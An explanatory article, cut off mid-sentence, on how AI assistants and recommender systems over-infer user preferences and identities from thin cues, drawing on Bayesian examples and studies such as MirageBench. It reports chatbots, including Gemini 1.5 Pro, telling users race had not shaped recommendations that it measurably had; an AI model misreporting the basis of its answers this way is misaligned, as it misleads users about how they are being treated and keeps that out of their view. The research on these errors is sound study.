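# How AI assistants misjudge what users want from thin evidence, and what recommender systems teach about it

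## What an assistant knows about its user, and how one cue can mislead it

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude adapt their answers to the person using them. They rely partly on what that person has told them and partly on what they infer, which can be wrong. Suppose a woman who eats everything asks her assistant for a vegan lasagne recipe because a vegan friend is coming to dinner. The next week she asks for a quick lunch and gets a tofu recipe. In the autumn she asks for restaurants for a trip to Lisbon, and the list leaves out seafood restaurants. The assistant has treated her as a vegan since that one lasagne request, though she never said she was one.

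Designers of recommender systems have worked on much the same problem for over twenty years. A recommender system is software that picks from a large stock of films, products or articles the few that a particular person is likely to want. The traditional method, collaborative filtering, looks for patterns in many people's histories. If readers who bought the same ten books also bought an eleventh, the system offers the eleventh to the next reader who bought those ten. According to *Revisiting Prompt Engineering* (2025), such methods do well when data are plentiful and worse in a cold start, when the system has little or no relevant history for a user.

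An assistant like ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a huge collection of texts, then train it further to follow instructions in ordinary language (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025, *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*). The model's information about who is typing comes from the prompt, the text it receives before it answers, which consists of the user's message, the conversation so far, and any notes about the user that the surrounding software adds.

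### From a cue to an answer

The lasagne reaches the Lisbon restaurants in four steps: the system observes something, infers something from it, stores the result and later uses it.

A cue is anything an assistant can observe about a user that may bear on a preference, such as a remark, a name, a writing style or a past request. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved notes, files and the contents of connected apps such as Gmail among the possible sources of cues. Some cues are reactions to what the system has just done. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose, such as a rating, a thumbs-up or an answer to a question. Implicit feedback is behaviour that a system treats as a sign of preference, such as a click, a purchase, the time spent on a video or a follow-up message, though the user may have acted for another reason.

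Information is stated if the user said it and inferred if the system concluded it. Someone who types "Remember that I'm vegan", an example from the help pages for Meta's assistant, has stated that they are vegan. The woman with the lasagne has stated only what she wants to cook. A system can infer a good deal from a short message. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants help with an email asking her manager for sick leave. A model can plausibly infer her position at work, her relationship with the manager and something about her health, although she mentioned none of these. An over-inference is a claim that goes beyond what the available evidence supports. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) classified between 35% and 49% of the claims that twelve models made about users as over-inferences.

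The software may keep the conclusion as a memory entry, a short note that it can put into later prompts. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) explains that a user can ask for an entry or the system can create one from its own inference. CJR's *Your Chatbot’s Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) describes a study of 2,050 ChatGPT entries, of which users had asked for only 4%. A system's user model is everything it holds about one user and uses to shape its output. In a recommender, this is typically a vector, a list of numbers that nobody reads, while in an assistant it is often a set of notes in plain English.

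When the woman asks about Lisbon months later, the software places the entry beside her question, and the model takes it into account in its answer. The entry may also affect the search the model runs before answering, since OpenAI gives dietary preferences as an example of what ChatGPT can use to refine a restaurant search. Even a correct entry can make an answer worse. Using information about a user where the request doesn't call for it is known as over-personalization, whether or not the information is correct. For example, a woman who really is vegan doesn't want her diet mentioned in a cover letter.

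A very similar lasagne appears in results that the company Vectorize published for its memory system, from a test built on the chat histories of invented users. One user was considering a vegan lasagne for a family gathering and asked about a ricotta substitute made from cashews. The system recorded the request in a memory entry and added that it indicated "a preference for vegan cooking". In another entry about the same lasagne, the system wrote of "a commitment to plant-based eating". That same day, the user was planning a dinner with chicken and vegetables and asked for a chicken fajitas recipe. The user had also asked about other vegan pasta dishes, so it is fair to infer a liking for vegan cooking, but not a commitment to plant-based eating.

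### What a request for a vegan recipe can mean

A preference is a lasting inclination and comes in degrees, so plenty of people like vegan food and eat it twice a week without being vegan. Being vegan is a fact about a person and a much stricter matter. To count vegans for *How Many Adult Vegans Are in the U.S.?*, Mangels, Stahler and Wasserman (2026) polled 2,096 American adults about their eating behaviour and offered an answer beginning "I never eat meat, fish, seafood, poultry, dairy". One vegan dinner can't show that someone never eats these foods.

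A user may also want something only once. Monteiro and colleagues showed eighteen ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their own chat histories, and one of them found that a single request had been treated as an ongoing pattern. "I only asked you one time," she objected. Even telling the assistant plainly may not prevent the mistake. A writer for Android Authority had a chatbot simulate stock purchases and made clear that this was just for fun. Almost six months later, when the writer was planning real investments, the chatbot brought up one of the imaginary stocks and reported how much it had gained.

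A cue can also reflect someone else's wishes, as with the vegan friend. *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026), a Google paper on the feature that connects the Gemini assistant to a user's mail, photos and other Google services, lists this confusion among the known faults. The model may infer from a receipt for heavy-metal concert tickets that the buyer enjoys heavy metal, when the tickets were a birthday present for a brother. Shared household accounts cause the same problem. Some text in a chat expresses nobody's wishes. Another participant in the study by Monteiro and colleagues had pasted in a job advertisement, and the system treated a detail of the advertised job as a fact about the applicant.

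Even a request that does concern the user supports only limited guesses about them. *Know It, Act on It* (2026), a study of how models use what they remember, gives an example in its rules for writing test conversations. A person with a family history of diabetes on their mother's side asks only for low-sugar recipes. Under the rules, a reader may guess that this person watches their sugar intake, but not that diabetes runs in the mother's family. If the person mentions that their mother takes metformin, a diabetes drug, the guess about the family becomes reasonable.

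### The vegan recipe in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, gives how much a cue should change an assistant's estimate of what a user wants. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) defines the prior as the probability before new evidence and the posterior as the probability after it, and explains that the posterior then becomes the prior for the next piece of evidence.

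The numbers that follow are invented. Say that 3% of an assistant's users are vegan. Over some period a vegan asks for a vegan recipe with probability 0.5. Anyone else asks with probability 0.05, for a guest or out of curiosity. Among 10,000 users there are then 300 vegans, of whom 150 ask, and 9,700 others, of whom 485 ask. That makes 635 people with a vegan recipe in their history, and 150 of them are vegan:

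P(vegan | request) = (0.03 × 0.5) / (0.03 × 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.05) = 0.015 / 0.0635 ≈ 24%

The request makes the person almost eight times as likely to be vegan, but there is still a three-in-four chance that they are not.

The tofu lunch comes from looking at the cue alone. Vegans are ten times as likely as other people to make the request, but there are thirty-two times as many other people, so the chance that the user is vegan is only 24%. The share of vegans in the population is the base rate. Ignoring it amounts to assuming that half the population is vegan, which would raise the chance to 91%. The Packer's report on a July 2023 Gallup poll puts vegans at 1% of Americans, and with that base rate the 24% falls to 9%.

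Language models can do this arithmetic. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) finds that models use base rates quite accurately when someone asks them to reason about a case. But they may well not use them when a person asks for lunch ideas, since that person hasn't asked for an estimate of how many people are vegan.

Now the woman asks for a second vegan recipe, a dessert. If her two requests are independent, meaning that each had its own chance of occurring, 24% becomes the prior for a second calculation. Of the 150 vegans, 75 ask a second time. Of the 485 others, about 24 do. The posterior is 75 out of 99, or 76%. But if the dessert is for the same Saturday, the requests are not independent. Anyone cooking for a vegan guest needs a dessert as well as a lasagne, whatever they eat themselves, so the second request is as likely from a non-vegan host as from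 a vegan one, and the figure stays at 24%.

| What the assistant has seen | If 3% of users are vegan | If 1% are |
|---|---|---|
| One request | 24% | 9% |
| Two independent requests | 76% | 50% |
| Two requests for the same dinner | 24% | 9% |

It is easy to count one cause twice because a chat history shows the requests but seldom the reason behind them. Any later step that merely counts entries will treat the two Vectorize entries about a single lasagne as two pieces of evidence. The same error can occur with hundreds of records. Woodward (2026), in *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, warned Google's users that hundreds of photos taken at a golf course might lead the system to assume that a parent loves golf when the parent is only there for a son. Because all the photos have the same explanation, hundreds of them are no better evidence of a love of golf than one.

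The last error is recording a probability as a fact, which can happen even when the probability is correct. Suppose the system estimates a 76% chance that a user is vegan, then writes down "User is vegan". About one in four such notes will be false, and their wording doesn't show which. Later steps treat the note as certain, and under Bayes' rule, later evidence, such as the user cooking chicken, cannot lower a prior of 100%.

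In an experiment by Qiu and colleagues, an assistant has five rounds to learn the tastes of a simulated user, whose preferences for price, duration, stops and departure time are fixed but hidden. Each round, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user wanted. The researchers' Bayesian Assistant, a small program rather than a language model, holds a probability for each of 624 possible sets of tastes, instead of settling on one, and revises them all after every choice. Its accuracy on new flights rose from 58% after the first round to 81% after the fifth. The best of eight language models ended at 58%, and most barely improved after the first round.

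The models in that test, among them Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 Mini, are well behind today's. But they also got far more help than a real user would give, because the simulated user announced the right answer every time. Training can change the result. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) compared three versions of one small model on the same flights. The original agreed with the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations about as often as expected by chance. A version trained on the users' true choices agreed 69% of the time. A version trained on the Bayesian Assistant's own guesses, many of them wrong, agreed 84% of the time, so the model apparently learned more from those guesses than from the right answers.

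### How far the comparison with recommenders goes

AI assistants and recommender systems both work from weak signals. People click on a film or ask for a recipe for many possible reasons, and lasting taste is only one of them. Both kinds of system also have data on only part of a person's life. The woman's steak dinners never came up in her conversations with the assistant, just as a shop has no record of what its customers buy elsewhere. And both learn from behaviour they helped cause. If the assistant suggests tofu and she cooks it because the recipe is on the screen, her choice looks like evidence that the assistant was right about her tastes. In *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization*, a position paper about recommenders in the age of LLMs, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) say that a readable user model could reveal, among other things, when temporary behaviour has been misread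 as a durable preference.

Assistants are less like recommenders in how they produce their output. A recommender chooses from a catalogue, so it can record which items it showed to whom, and a user who gets a poor row of suggestions can still search the rest. An assistant writes each answer afresh. There is no list of the answers it might have given, so nobody can look up what a mistaken belief left out. Nothing in the Lisbon list, for example, shows that fish restaurants were ever a possibility. The assistant can also state its belief as fact ("since you're vegan"), which a recommender can't do with a row of film posters.

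Another advantage of collaborative filtering is that it learns from many users at once, so its data include people who looked up one vegan recipe and then went back to chicken. An assistant that works from one person's notes can't compare that person with other users, so it has to rely on whatever base rates it learned in training.

Each form of user model has trade-offs. A vector can shift slightly with each click, but the user cannot read or dispute it. Liu and colleagues point out that users can read a profile in ordinary language and correct it in conversation, but that natural language is hard to compute over reliably. They also say flat tags are often too coarse to express conditions, exceptions and time limits. The tag "vegan", for example, omits the context in "cooked vegan once, for a guest", a note nearly as short that would have prevented the misunderstanding.

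Unlike a row of posters, an assistant can hold a conversation. Users can tell it things that no click could express; Liu and colleagues give the example of someone who wants nothing emotionally intense this week. The assistant can also ask whether the lasagne is for her or for a guest, and she can answer in two words. But it may not use her answer later. In one of the faults Venkatachary lists, a user tells Gemini "I don't usually eat steak" and gets a steakhouse recommendation a week later.

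## How a few facts become a full profile

In the lasagne example, one cue led to one false trait, but assistants can also infer most of a person's profile at once. Sun and colleagues invented a user called Alex Chen, who has told an assistant about working as a software engineer at a Seattle startup, going rock climbing last weekend, and owning a cat that knocked over the coffee this morning. When users like Alex ask what their home looks like, language models describe a modern, functional flat with warm lighting, comfortable seating and a few plants, even though none of these remarks is about a home.

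### Three remarks and six requests

Alex is one of 150 personas, or invented users, in MirageBench, a test that Sun and colleagues built to count such claims. Each persona has a profile of 15 attributes, such as occupation, diet, living situation and taste in media. The model being tested never sees the profile, only three remarks in the persona's voice, which usually reveal a job and one or two hobbies. Fifty personas fit common expectations, like a female nurse who enjoys yoga, fifty defy them, like a male kindergarten teacher who competes in powerlifting, and fifty do neither.

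Each persona then makes six requests, asking the model to write a dating profile and a letter of recommendation, plan a weekend in an unfamiliar city, choose a $100 birthday gift, describe the user's home, and say what stresses the user most. Claude Opus 4.7 grades the responses as an LLM judge. It picks out every claim about the user, compares it with the three remarks, and gives it one of four labels.

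| Label | What the claim does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates what the user said | A user who went climbing and loved it enjoys climbing |
| Reasonable | Adds one common-sense step | A user still watching anime at 4 a.m. might be a night owl |
| Stereotype | Puts a group's typical traits in place of evidence about the person | A software engineer has a modern, functional flat |
| Fabricated | Has no basis in the remarks | A climber with a cat is looking for a partner who shares a passion for adventure |

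Stereotype and fabricated claims together make up the over-inferences:

over-inference rate = (stereotype claims + fabricated claims) / all claims about the user

The twelve models produced 143,616 claims, or about 13 per response. Over-inference rates ranged from 35.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 48.7% for the small open model Qwen3-8B. The mean was 41.6%, so a typical response contained five or six claims that the remarks did not support. Pure invention was about three times as common as stereotyping (31.1% of claims against 10.5%). The over-inference rate varied more with the request than with the model.

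| Request | Over-inference rate | Fabricated | Stereotype | Reasonable | Grounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe my home | 57.8% | 38.0% | 19.8% | 27.2% | 15.0% |
| Letter of recommendation | 48.2% | 40.4% | 7.8% | 39.8% | 12.0% |
| What stresses me most | 39.8% | 30.7% | 9.1% | 38.2% | 22.0% |
| Weekend plan | 38.7% | 28.5% | 10.2% | 35.3% | 26.0% |
| Dating profile | 28.5% | 24.0% | 4.5% | 37.5% | 34.0% |
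| Birthday gift | 27.0% | 18.3% | 8.8% | 32.9% | 40.0% |

An assistant can use a hobby the user has mentioned to suggest a gift, such as a chalk bag for a climber, but the user's remarks don't help it suggest a home.

The rate was 44.8% for personas who fit expectations and 37.0% for those who defy them, and all twelve models showed the gap. The rate for neutral personas was 43.9%, almost as high as for the stereotypical ones, so it seems more likely that a surprising fact reduces guessing than that stereotypes increase it. For example, no stock description fits a persona who teaches kindergarten, has just knitted a scarf and has lifted 500 pounds in the gym.

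### Why models fill the gaps

Sun and colleagues propose three causes, the first of which is length. A long answer soon uses up three remarks, and anything more it says about the user has to come from somewhere else. They found a correlation of 0.59 between the length of an answer and its over-inference rate, though this figure is based on the models' own audits of their answers, not the judge's labels. Length does little to explain why some models over-infer more than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro made slightly more claims than Qwen3-8B (12,958 against 12,687) but had the lowest over-inference rate, while Qwen3-8B had the highest.

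The second cause is population averages. A model that learns to predict the next word also learns which words tend to appear near "software engineer". If it has no information about this engineer's flat, it will most likely describe a typical engineer's flat. Consistent with this, the home request drew the largest share of stereotype claims.

The third is genre. A letter of recommendation has to name achievements, so models could supply them without inferring anything about the user. They wrote that the user had "demonstrated exceptional leadership" or mentored junior colleagues. In these letters, 40.4% of the claims were fabrications and only 7.8% were stereotypes.

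All three are explanations after the fact, and the experiment did not distinguish between them. None requires the model to be wrong about how much information it has. The same models made very few unsupported claims when prompted simply to state what the three remarks implied.

### How much weight the figures can bear

MirageBench encourages some of the guessing it counts. It instructs every model to "be specific and personalized", and the home request asks for a description of what the model *thinks* the home looks like. A user who asks for that wants a guess and will take the answer as one, so the 57.8% is a poor measure of how often assistants mislead people. The 27.0% for gifts better reflects ordinary use, because someone who wants a gift idea hasn't asked for a profile.

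The judge also marks claims as fabricated when they follow only from the request itself. If a user asks for a weekend itinerary and the response says the user is planning a weekend trip, that claim counts as fabricated because none of the three remarks mentions travel. Sun and colleagues accept that this makes the rates for such tasks an upper bound.

The over-inference rate also isn't an error rate, because it counts any claim that goes beyond the remarks, even one that the persona's hidden profile shows to be true. This is a sensible way to measure over-inference, since a guess can be correct without being supported by the remarks. The judge did mark each claim as correct or incorrect against the profile, but the paper does not report those results. So we can't tell from MirageBench whether guesses based on group averages are any more accurate than guesses based on nothing.

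To check the judge, one person labelled 400 of the claims without seeing its labels, and the two agreed on 95% of them about whether the claim was an over-inference. The person was stricter in 14 of the 20 disagreements, and a second person might have been stricter still. The judge accepted "night owl" in the table of labels as reasonable, though it rests on one late night. The judge may also have favoured Claude Opus 4.6, a sister model that had the second-lowest rate, although Google's Gemini did slightly better. Some features of the test push the rate up and others push it down, so the order of the tasks is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

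### When the missing detail is an identity

A model can fill in a user's race, gender and age. These matter more than the décor of a flat because each leads to further assumptions.

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024), in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, sent seven chatbots about 120,000 requests from imaginary users who wanted suggestions for American universities, or for neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles or Chicago. Some users stated their race ("keep in mind, I am Black"). Others only hinted at it, for instance by mentioning volunteer work with an organization that mainly serves Black communities, or by writing in a dialect. The researchers then used official statistics to find the share of people in each recommended place who were of the user's race.

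Stating a race shifted the recommendations strongly towards places with more people of that race. Mentioning something associated with a race had a smaller but consistent effect. Dialect alone had little effect on the racial makeup of the places recommended, but it did change how they were described. With the same grades and worries about cost, Hispanic users read more about lenient admissions and Black users read more about part-time work.

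A user who asks the chatbot to keep their race in mind probably wants it to count, but one who only mentions volunteering has made no such request and may not belong to the group at all. The chatbots adjusted their suggestions in both cases, though not necessarily by the same amount, and their answers were unreliable when users asked whether race had played a part. Gemini 1.5 Pro suggested neighbourhoods that were on average 11% Black when the request gave no hint of the user's race. The average was 18% for Black users whom it told that race had not influenced the list.

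*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) tested whether a user's plain statement of who they are corrects what a model infers from such hints, using 14,000 scripted conversations and three small open models. A user might introduce himself as a man and then ask for advice about clothing design and other interests that people associate with women. To find out how the model represented the user, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the user's group from the numbers inside the model.

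The models mostly retained what users had said about themselves when the conversation stayed neutral, but less so when it turned to stereotyped topics. For white and non-binary users, and for users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe on Google's Gemma 2 indicated the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of conversations and the stated group in only 24% to 39%. Meta's Llama 3.1 retained most statements but still registered the wrong gender up to 39% of the time.

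The probe readings only partly carried over into the models' answers. When users asked outright what their race or gender was, the models hardly ever named the stereotyped group. But the effect did appear in Gemma's advice and stories, where an extra 8% to 26% of answers mentioned the stereotyped gender. The probes were also imperfect, and in neutral conversations with users who had not given their age, those for Gemma and Llama drifted towards classing the users as children. The experiment supports the claim that a series of hints can weaken the influence of a stated fact, at least in small models that are now old.

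Neplenbroek and colleagues also tried to fix this by adjusting the model's internal numbers. Shifting them towards the group the user had stated worked well. When the user hadn't stated a group, the researchers shifted the numbers towards "no information", but the answers then mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

### The same group, signalled four ways

These experiments assume that a name or a hobby affects the answer because the model takes it as a sign of the user's group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million prompts that asked for medical, salary or legal advice. They chose questions whose right answer does not depend on race or gender, and signalled the same group through a first name, a dialect, an earlier chat by someone from that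 group, or an explicit label such as "Black male".

For every prompt, they recorded how far each cue shifted the answer from the model's answer without a cue. They then correlated the shifts from different cues. A correlation of 1 means two cues shift the answers in the same pattern, and 0 means the patterns are unrelated.

| Cues compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Different lists of names for one group | 0.99 |
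| Two collections of earlier chats for one group | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit labels for one group | 0.84 |
| Earlier chats and other cues for one group | about 0.7 |
| Dialect and other cues for one group | 0.49 |
| Different kinds of cue for one group, overall | 0.66 |
| One kind of cue for Black and for White users | 0.98 |

A Black-sounding and a White-sounding name matched each other better than two different kinds of signal for Black users did. The opposite should have happened if the models were reacting to the group, so the kind of cue mattered more than the group it stood for. Even the 0.84 agreement between names and labels may overstate the effect of a shared identity. Both reached the model as a line of stored memory placed before the request, and some of the agreement could come from that format.

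In many cases the models did not recognize the user's group. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 for the user's race, it identified as Black 99% of the users labeled "Black", but only 9% to 36% of those with a typically Black name, 10% of those writing in African American English and under 2% of those with an earlier chat. OLMo 2, a small open model, never inferred from the dialect that the user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed any other model's. Wording can evidently change advice without any inference about the person.

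This complicates the study of stereotypes. For race, a test with only one kind of cue would have got the direction of the Black–White difference wrong in 32% of cases, taking the direction shown by most cues as correct. It also means that a changed answer is weak evidence of a belief about the user. The findings of Kantharuban and colleagues are less vulnerable to this problem than most, because the study measured whether recommendations moved towards the user's own group, which a mere reaction to unfamiliar wording would not cause.

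### The case for group averages

Despite the problems described so far, group averages can be useful evidence of what someone wants. A librarian helping a ten-year-old, for example, considers the child's age and doesn't start with Russian novels. A group average is a base rate for a narrower population, and neglecting the base rate was one of the errors behind the tofu lunch.

Rich (1979), in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, built a program called Grundy on that reasoning. Grundy recommended novels to strangers, so every user was a cold start. It asked them for a few words describing themselves, and each word could activate a stereotype, Rich's term for a bundle of traits that tend to occur together. The "sports person" stereotype predicted a taste for thrills and little patience with romance. Every prediction had a confidence rating from 0 to 1,000, and the defaults for people in general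 were rated so low that almost any specific information replaced them.

Where stereotypes disagreed, Grundy took an average weighted by the ratings. Suppose that one stereotype puts a woman's interest in romance at +3 with a rating of 700, while "sports person" puts it at −5 with a rating of 500:

(3 × 700 − 5 × 500) / (700 + 500) = −400 / 1,200 ≈ −0.3

The result is close to zero on a scale from −5 to +5, and Grundy would also lower its confidence because the predictions conflict.

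Grundy made crude guesses. When a user named John Greene described himself as Jewish, among other things, the program inferred that he was politically liberal and interested in religion. It recommended a novel about a girl who nearly becomes a nun. He declined, so it asked him about its reasons for the choice one by one, starting with those it was least sure of. It found that he had no interest in religious questions and changed that entry in his profile. In *Building and Exploiting User Models* (1979), Rich reported that stereotypes, though "inherently imperfect", contributed significantly to useful user models.

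The vegan example shows why they can help at first and should matter less later. Suppose 10% of yoga teachers are vegan, compared with 3% of users in general, and keep the other invented numbers the same. Suppose also that a non-vegan is thirty times as likely as a vegan to ask for a chicken recipe.

| What the assistant has seen | Chance of being vegan, any user | Chance of being vegan, yoga teacher |
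|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | 10% |
| A request for a vegan recipe | 24% | 53% |
| The same, then a request for a chicken recipe | 1% | 4% |

Knowing the woman's job more than doubles the estimate after one ambiguous request, but hardly matters after the chicken request. Ninety percent of yoga teachers are not vegan, so the group average alone never justified writing "vegan" in anyone's profile.

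The figures also assume that she teaches yoga. If the assistant only suspects this because she once asked about mats, and the suspicion has a one-in-five chance of being right, the 53% falls to 32%. Guesses about which groups a person belongs to are often that unreliable. *ExpertIVS* (2026), which simulates individual people's answers to a values survey, found that demographic details helped when direct evidence of a person's values was missing. Inferring demographic details from a description of someone's values was harder, with models' average accuracy ranging from 39.5% (for Kenya) to 59.2% (for the United Kingdom).

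### What group information adds to a person's own record

In *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025) had nine open models predict whether each of 5,775 users of a debating website would agree with a statement. With no information about the user, the models scored 50.5 on average, roughly what guessing would give. The average rose to 56.0 with demographic details, 56.5 with the user's earlier opinions, and 57.8 with both, so demographics added little once a model had the opinions.

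Broken down by subject, the results show that demographics helped most with politics and religion and barely at all with sports and entertainment, where the user's own opinions were the better guide. But the "demographics" included the political and religious outlook that users gave on the site, and knowing that someone calls himself a libertarian agnostic is more like knowing an opinion than knowing an age. The results therefore give little support for using a person's group to guess the tastes that assistants mostly deal with, such as those in food, films and holidays.

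Wang, Carroll and colleagues (2026), in *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?*, asked GPT-5 to predict where 1,000 residents of Shenzhen went next on a Monday afternoon, with 100 places to choose from. Its first choice was right 5.6% of the time with no record of previous days and 18.5% with six days of records. Adding the person's real age band, gender, occupation and income did not detectably improve accuracy overall. When the researchers used another person's details instead, accuracy fell by 5.4 percentage points.

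So the model was using the demographic details, but the correct ones did not help, probably because true details mostly repeat what the record already implies, while false ones contradict it. An assistant that has to guess a user's group therefore risks real damage from a wrong guess for almost no benefit from a right one.

Adding more details about a person does not help either. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) examined prompts that describe a person's background so that a model will judge texts as that person would, for example by rating their offensiveness. The model's agreement with human judgements declined once the prompt listed more than one to three attributes. The paper recommends leaving out all attributes unless someone has checked which ones help.

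In *Measuring and Mitigating Identity-Cue Preference Drift in LLM-based Recommender Systems*, Gan and Dong (2026) tested how mentioning a user's group changes the recommendations an LLM makes from that user's history. They gave three LLMs 25 items from a user's film or music history and asked for recommendations. Then they repeated the request with one added sentence, such as one saying the user is female. Because any rewording can alter an LLM's list, they also tried three paraphrases that didn't mention identity.

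On a scale where 0 means identical lists, paraphrases alone moved the lists by 0.45 to 0.61. The identity sentence moved them by 0.52 to 0.64, which in each matched comparison was 0.03 to 0.08 more. That is a small addition to a lot of noise, but it had a direction. For each recommended item, Gan and Dong subtracted its popularity among all users from its popularity in the user's group, and then compared the averages:

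shift towards the group = average difference in the list with the cue − average difference in the list without it

The shift was positive for every model on both datasets. Although the user's history had not changed, the list moved towards what other women, or other young adults, like.

It is less clear whether the user was worse off as a result, because the paper gives no accuracy figures for the lists made from history alone. Gan and Dong tried moving items that were especially popular in the user's group down the list, and moved them further for users with unusual histories. The share of lists containing at least one item that the user went on to like rose from 84% to 88%, although a measure of the overall ranking fell slightly. The rise suggests that some of the group's favourites had been taking the place of items that suited the user better.

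Accurate guesses about a group can still be a problem. Kantharuban and colleagues point to redlining, the American practice of denying housing and services to minorities outside certain areas. A chatbot that steers Black renters towards Black neighbourhoods repeats that pattern even if the average Black renter would be happy there. But leaving identity out did not make the advice neutral. When users gave no hint of their race, the chatbots recommended much the same places as they did to White users, so everyone else had to reveal more about themselves to get equally suitable suggestions.

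They argue that a model should use identity only where the user wants it to, and should say when it has done so. Grundy could do the second in 1979 because it stored the names of the stereotypes behind each belief about a reader.

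## What a click or a reply says about what someone wants

John Greene could tell Grundy why he had turned down a novel. Most later recommenders have had to rely instead on implicit feedback, the record of what people click, buy or watch. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008) describes a recommender for a digital television service that could not collect ratings. Its only data were which channel each of about 300,000 set-top boxes was showing, and when.

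### Preference and confidence

A star rating shows how much someone liked a programme, but the number of times they watched it doesn't. People may watch their favourite film once and a series they only quite like every week. Repetition does make it less likely that they were watching by chance. Hu and colleagues therefore turned each viewing record into two numbers. The preference, p, is 1 if the user watched any of the programme and 0 otherwise. The confidence, c, depends on r, the number of times the user watched it (0.7 means 70% of one showing):

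c = 1 + αr

The constant α sets how fast confidence grows, and a value of 40 worked well. The recommender then looks for the predictions that make the following quantity as small as possible when added up over every user and every programme:

c × (p − prediction)²

The full formula also has a term that stops the model from fitting chance patterns in the data. An error about a programme that someone has watched ten times counts 401 times as much as the same error about one they have never watched. Unwatched programmes still count a little, as weak evidence that the person isn't interested.

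Suppose the service carries 42 vegan cookery programmes, so similar that the model gives them all the same score, and a woman has watched only one of them. Ignoring the further term, the best score is the average preference weighted by confidence. The programme she watched counts as a 1 with weight c, and the other 41 each count as a 0 with weight 1, so the score is c / (c + 41).

| How much of it she watched | Preference | Confidence | Score for vegan cookery |
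|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 1 | 5 | 0.11 |
| All of it, once | 1 | 41 | 0.50 |
| All of it, five times | 1 | 201 | 0.83 |

Without the confidence weights, the score would be 1/42, or about 0.02, in all three cases.

To test the idea, Hu and colleagues ranked all programmes for each user and checked how far down the list the ones the user first watched the following week appeared. A random order would put them 50% of the way down on average, and ranking by popularity put them at 16.5%. A model that predicted raw viewing amounts reached 13.4%, one that predicted only the 0 or 1 reached 10.5%, and one that also used confidence reached 8.6%. Some boxes had logged hundreds of viewings of one programme, so in these runs confidence grew with the logarithm of r. The test measures how well a model predicts what people watch, which may differ from what they enjoy, and the researchers had no way to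 observe enjoyment.

The memory entry "User is vegan" records a preference but not how certain it is. An assistant could also store the amount of evidence, for example "asked for a vegan recipe in one of forty recipe requests".

Counting how often someone watches or asks about something is only useful if the count covers separate occasions. Hu and colleagues ran into this problem when people fell asleep with the television on, because a whole evening of programmes then looked like choices. They halved the weight of the third programme after the last change of channel and cut the weight of the fifth by about 99%. An assistant should similarly give less weight to each of ten messages about one lasagne, because they all concern the same meal.

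### Why people click on things they don't want

A false positive is a click, purchase or view that a system counts as liking although the person did not like the item. *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Recommendation* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) estimates how common these are in three public datasets. On a Norwegian news site, 59% of clicks led to less than ten seconds of reading. In the other two datasets, about 7% of Amazon book purchases and 16% of visits to businesses on Yelp led to a rating below 3 out of 5. Ten seconds is a crude cut-off, since a reader who only wants a football score can find it in five seconds.

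Some false positives are accidental clicks. Others come from curiosity, which publishers exploit with clickbait (titles and pictures that promise more than the item delivers). People also trust items at the top of a list, so a click there is less reliable evidence of liking, as Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020) explain in their survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*. A purchase can be a false positive too, because it stays on record even if the buyer is disappointed and returns the item.

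Gifts can mislead a system for years. Techdirt's *Gay Or TiVo?* describes how its writer once ordered a book about the GMAT, a business-school entrance exam, for a friend. Amazon was still suggesting GMAT books long after the writer had finished business school. Shared accounts can also mislead a system. Hu and colleagues expected better predictions for people who watched a lot of television, but accuracy hardly improved once viewing rose above the lightest levels. They suspected that the set-top boxes with the most viewing belonged to households where several people watched the same television.

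People who notice that a system has misjudged their taste may choose things just to correct it, and those choices can mislead it too. In 2002 the Wall Street Journal reported on owners of TiVo, a video recorder that taped extra programmes based on what its owner had chosen to record. According to an extract in KDnuggets (2003), a film executive in Los Angeles found that his kept recording programmes with gay themes. He tried to stop it by recording war films and other "guy stuff", so some of his later choices reflected his effort to correct the machine as well as his taste. In Time's *A TiVo Into Your Soul*, the columnist asked for three programmes and got several more, including two in Spanish, which the columnist doesn't speak. The columnist spent a Sunday afternoon using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons to try to fix this.

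A false negative is the opposite error, in which a system mistakes inaction for dislike. Someone may miss a programme because they haven't heard of it, something else is on at the same time, or the system never showed it to them. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Denoising Implicit Feedback for Cold-start Recommendation*, found that new items suffer from both errors on Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app. New videos were 37.7% more common among the tenth of videos that scored highest for clickbait than among the lowest tenth. They also had a 28.3% higher share of the last three places in a session, which tired users scroll past quickly, than of the first three.

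### Discounting the clicks that don't fit

Methods that try to limit the damage from false positives are called denoising. The difficulty is that nobody has marked which clicks are false. Wang and colleagues found a clue in how recommenders learn. Early in training, a recommender predicts false positives worse than genuine ones, but by the end it has memorized both. They used this to reduce the weight of suspicious clicks during training:

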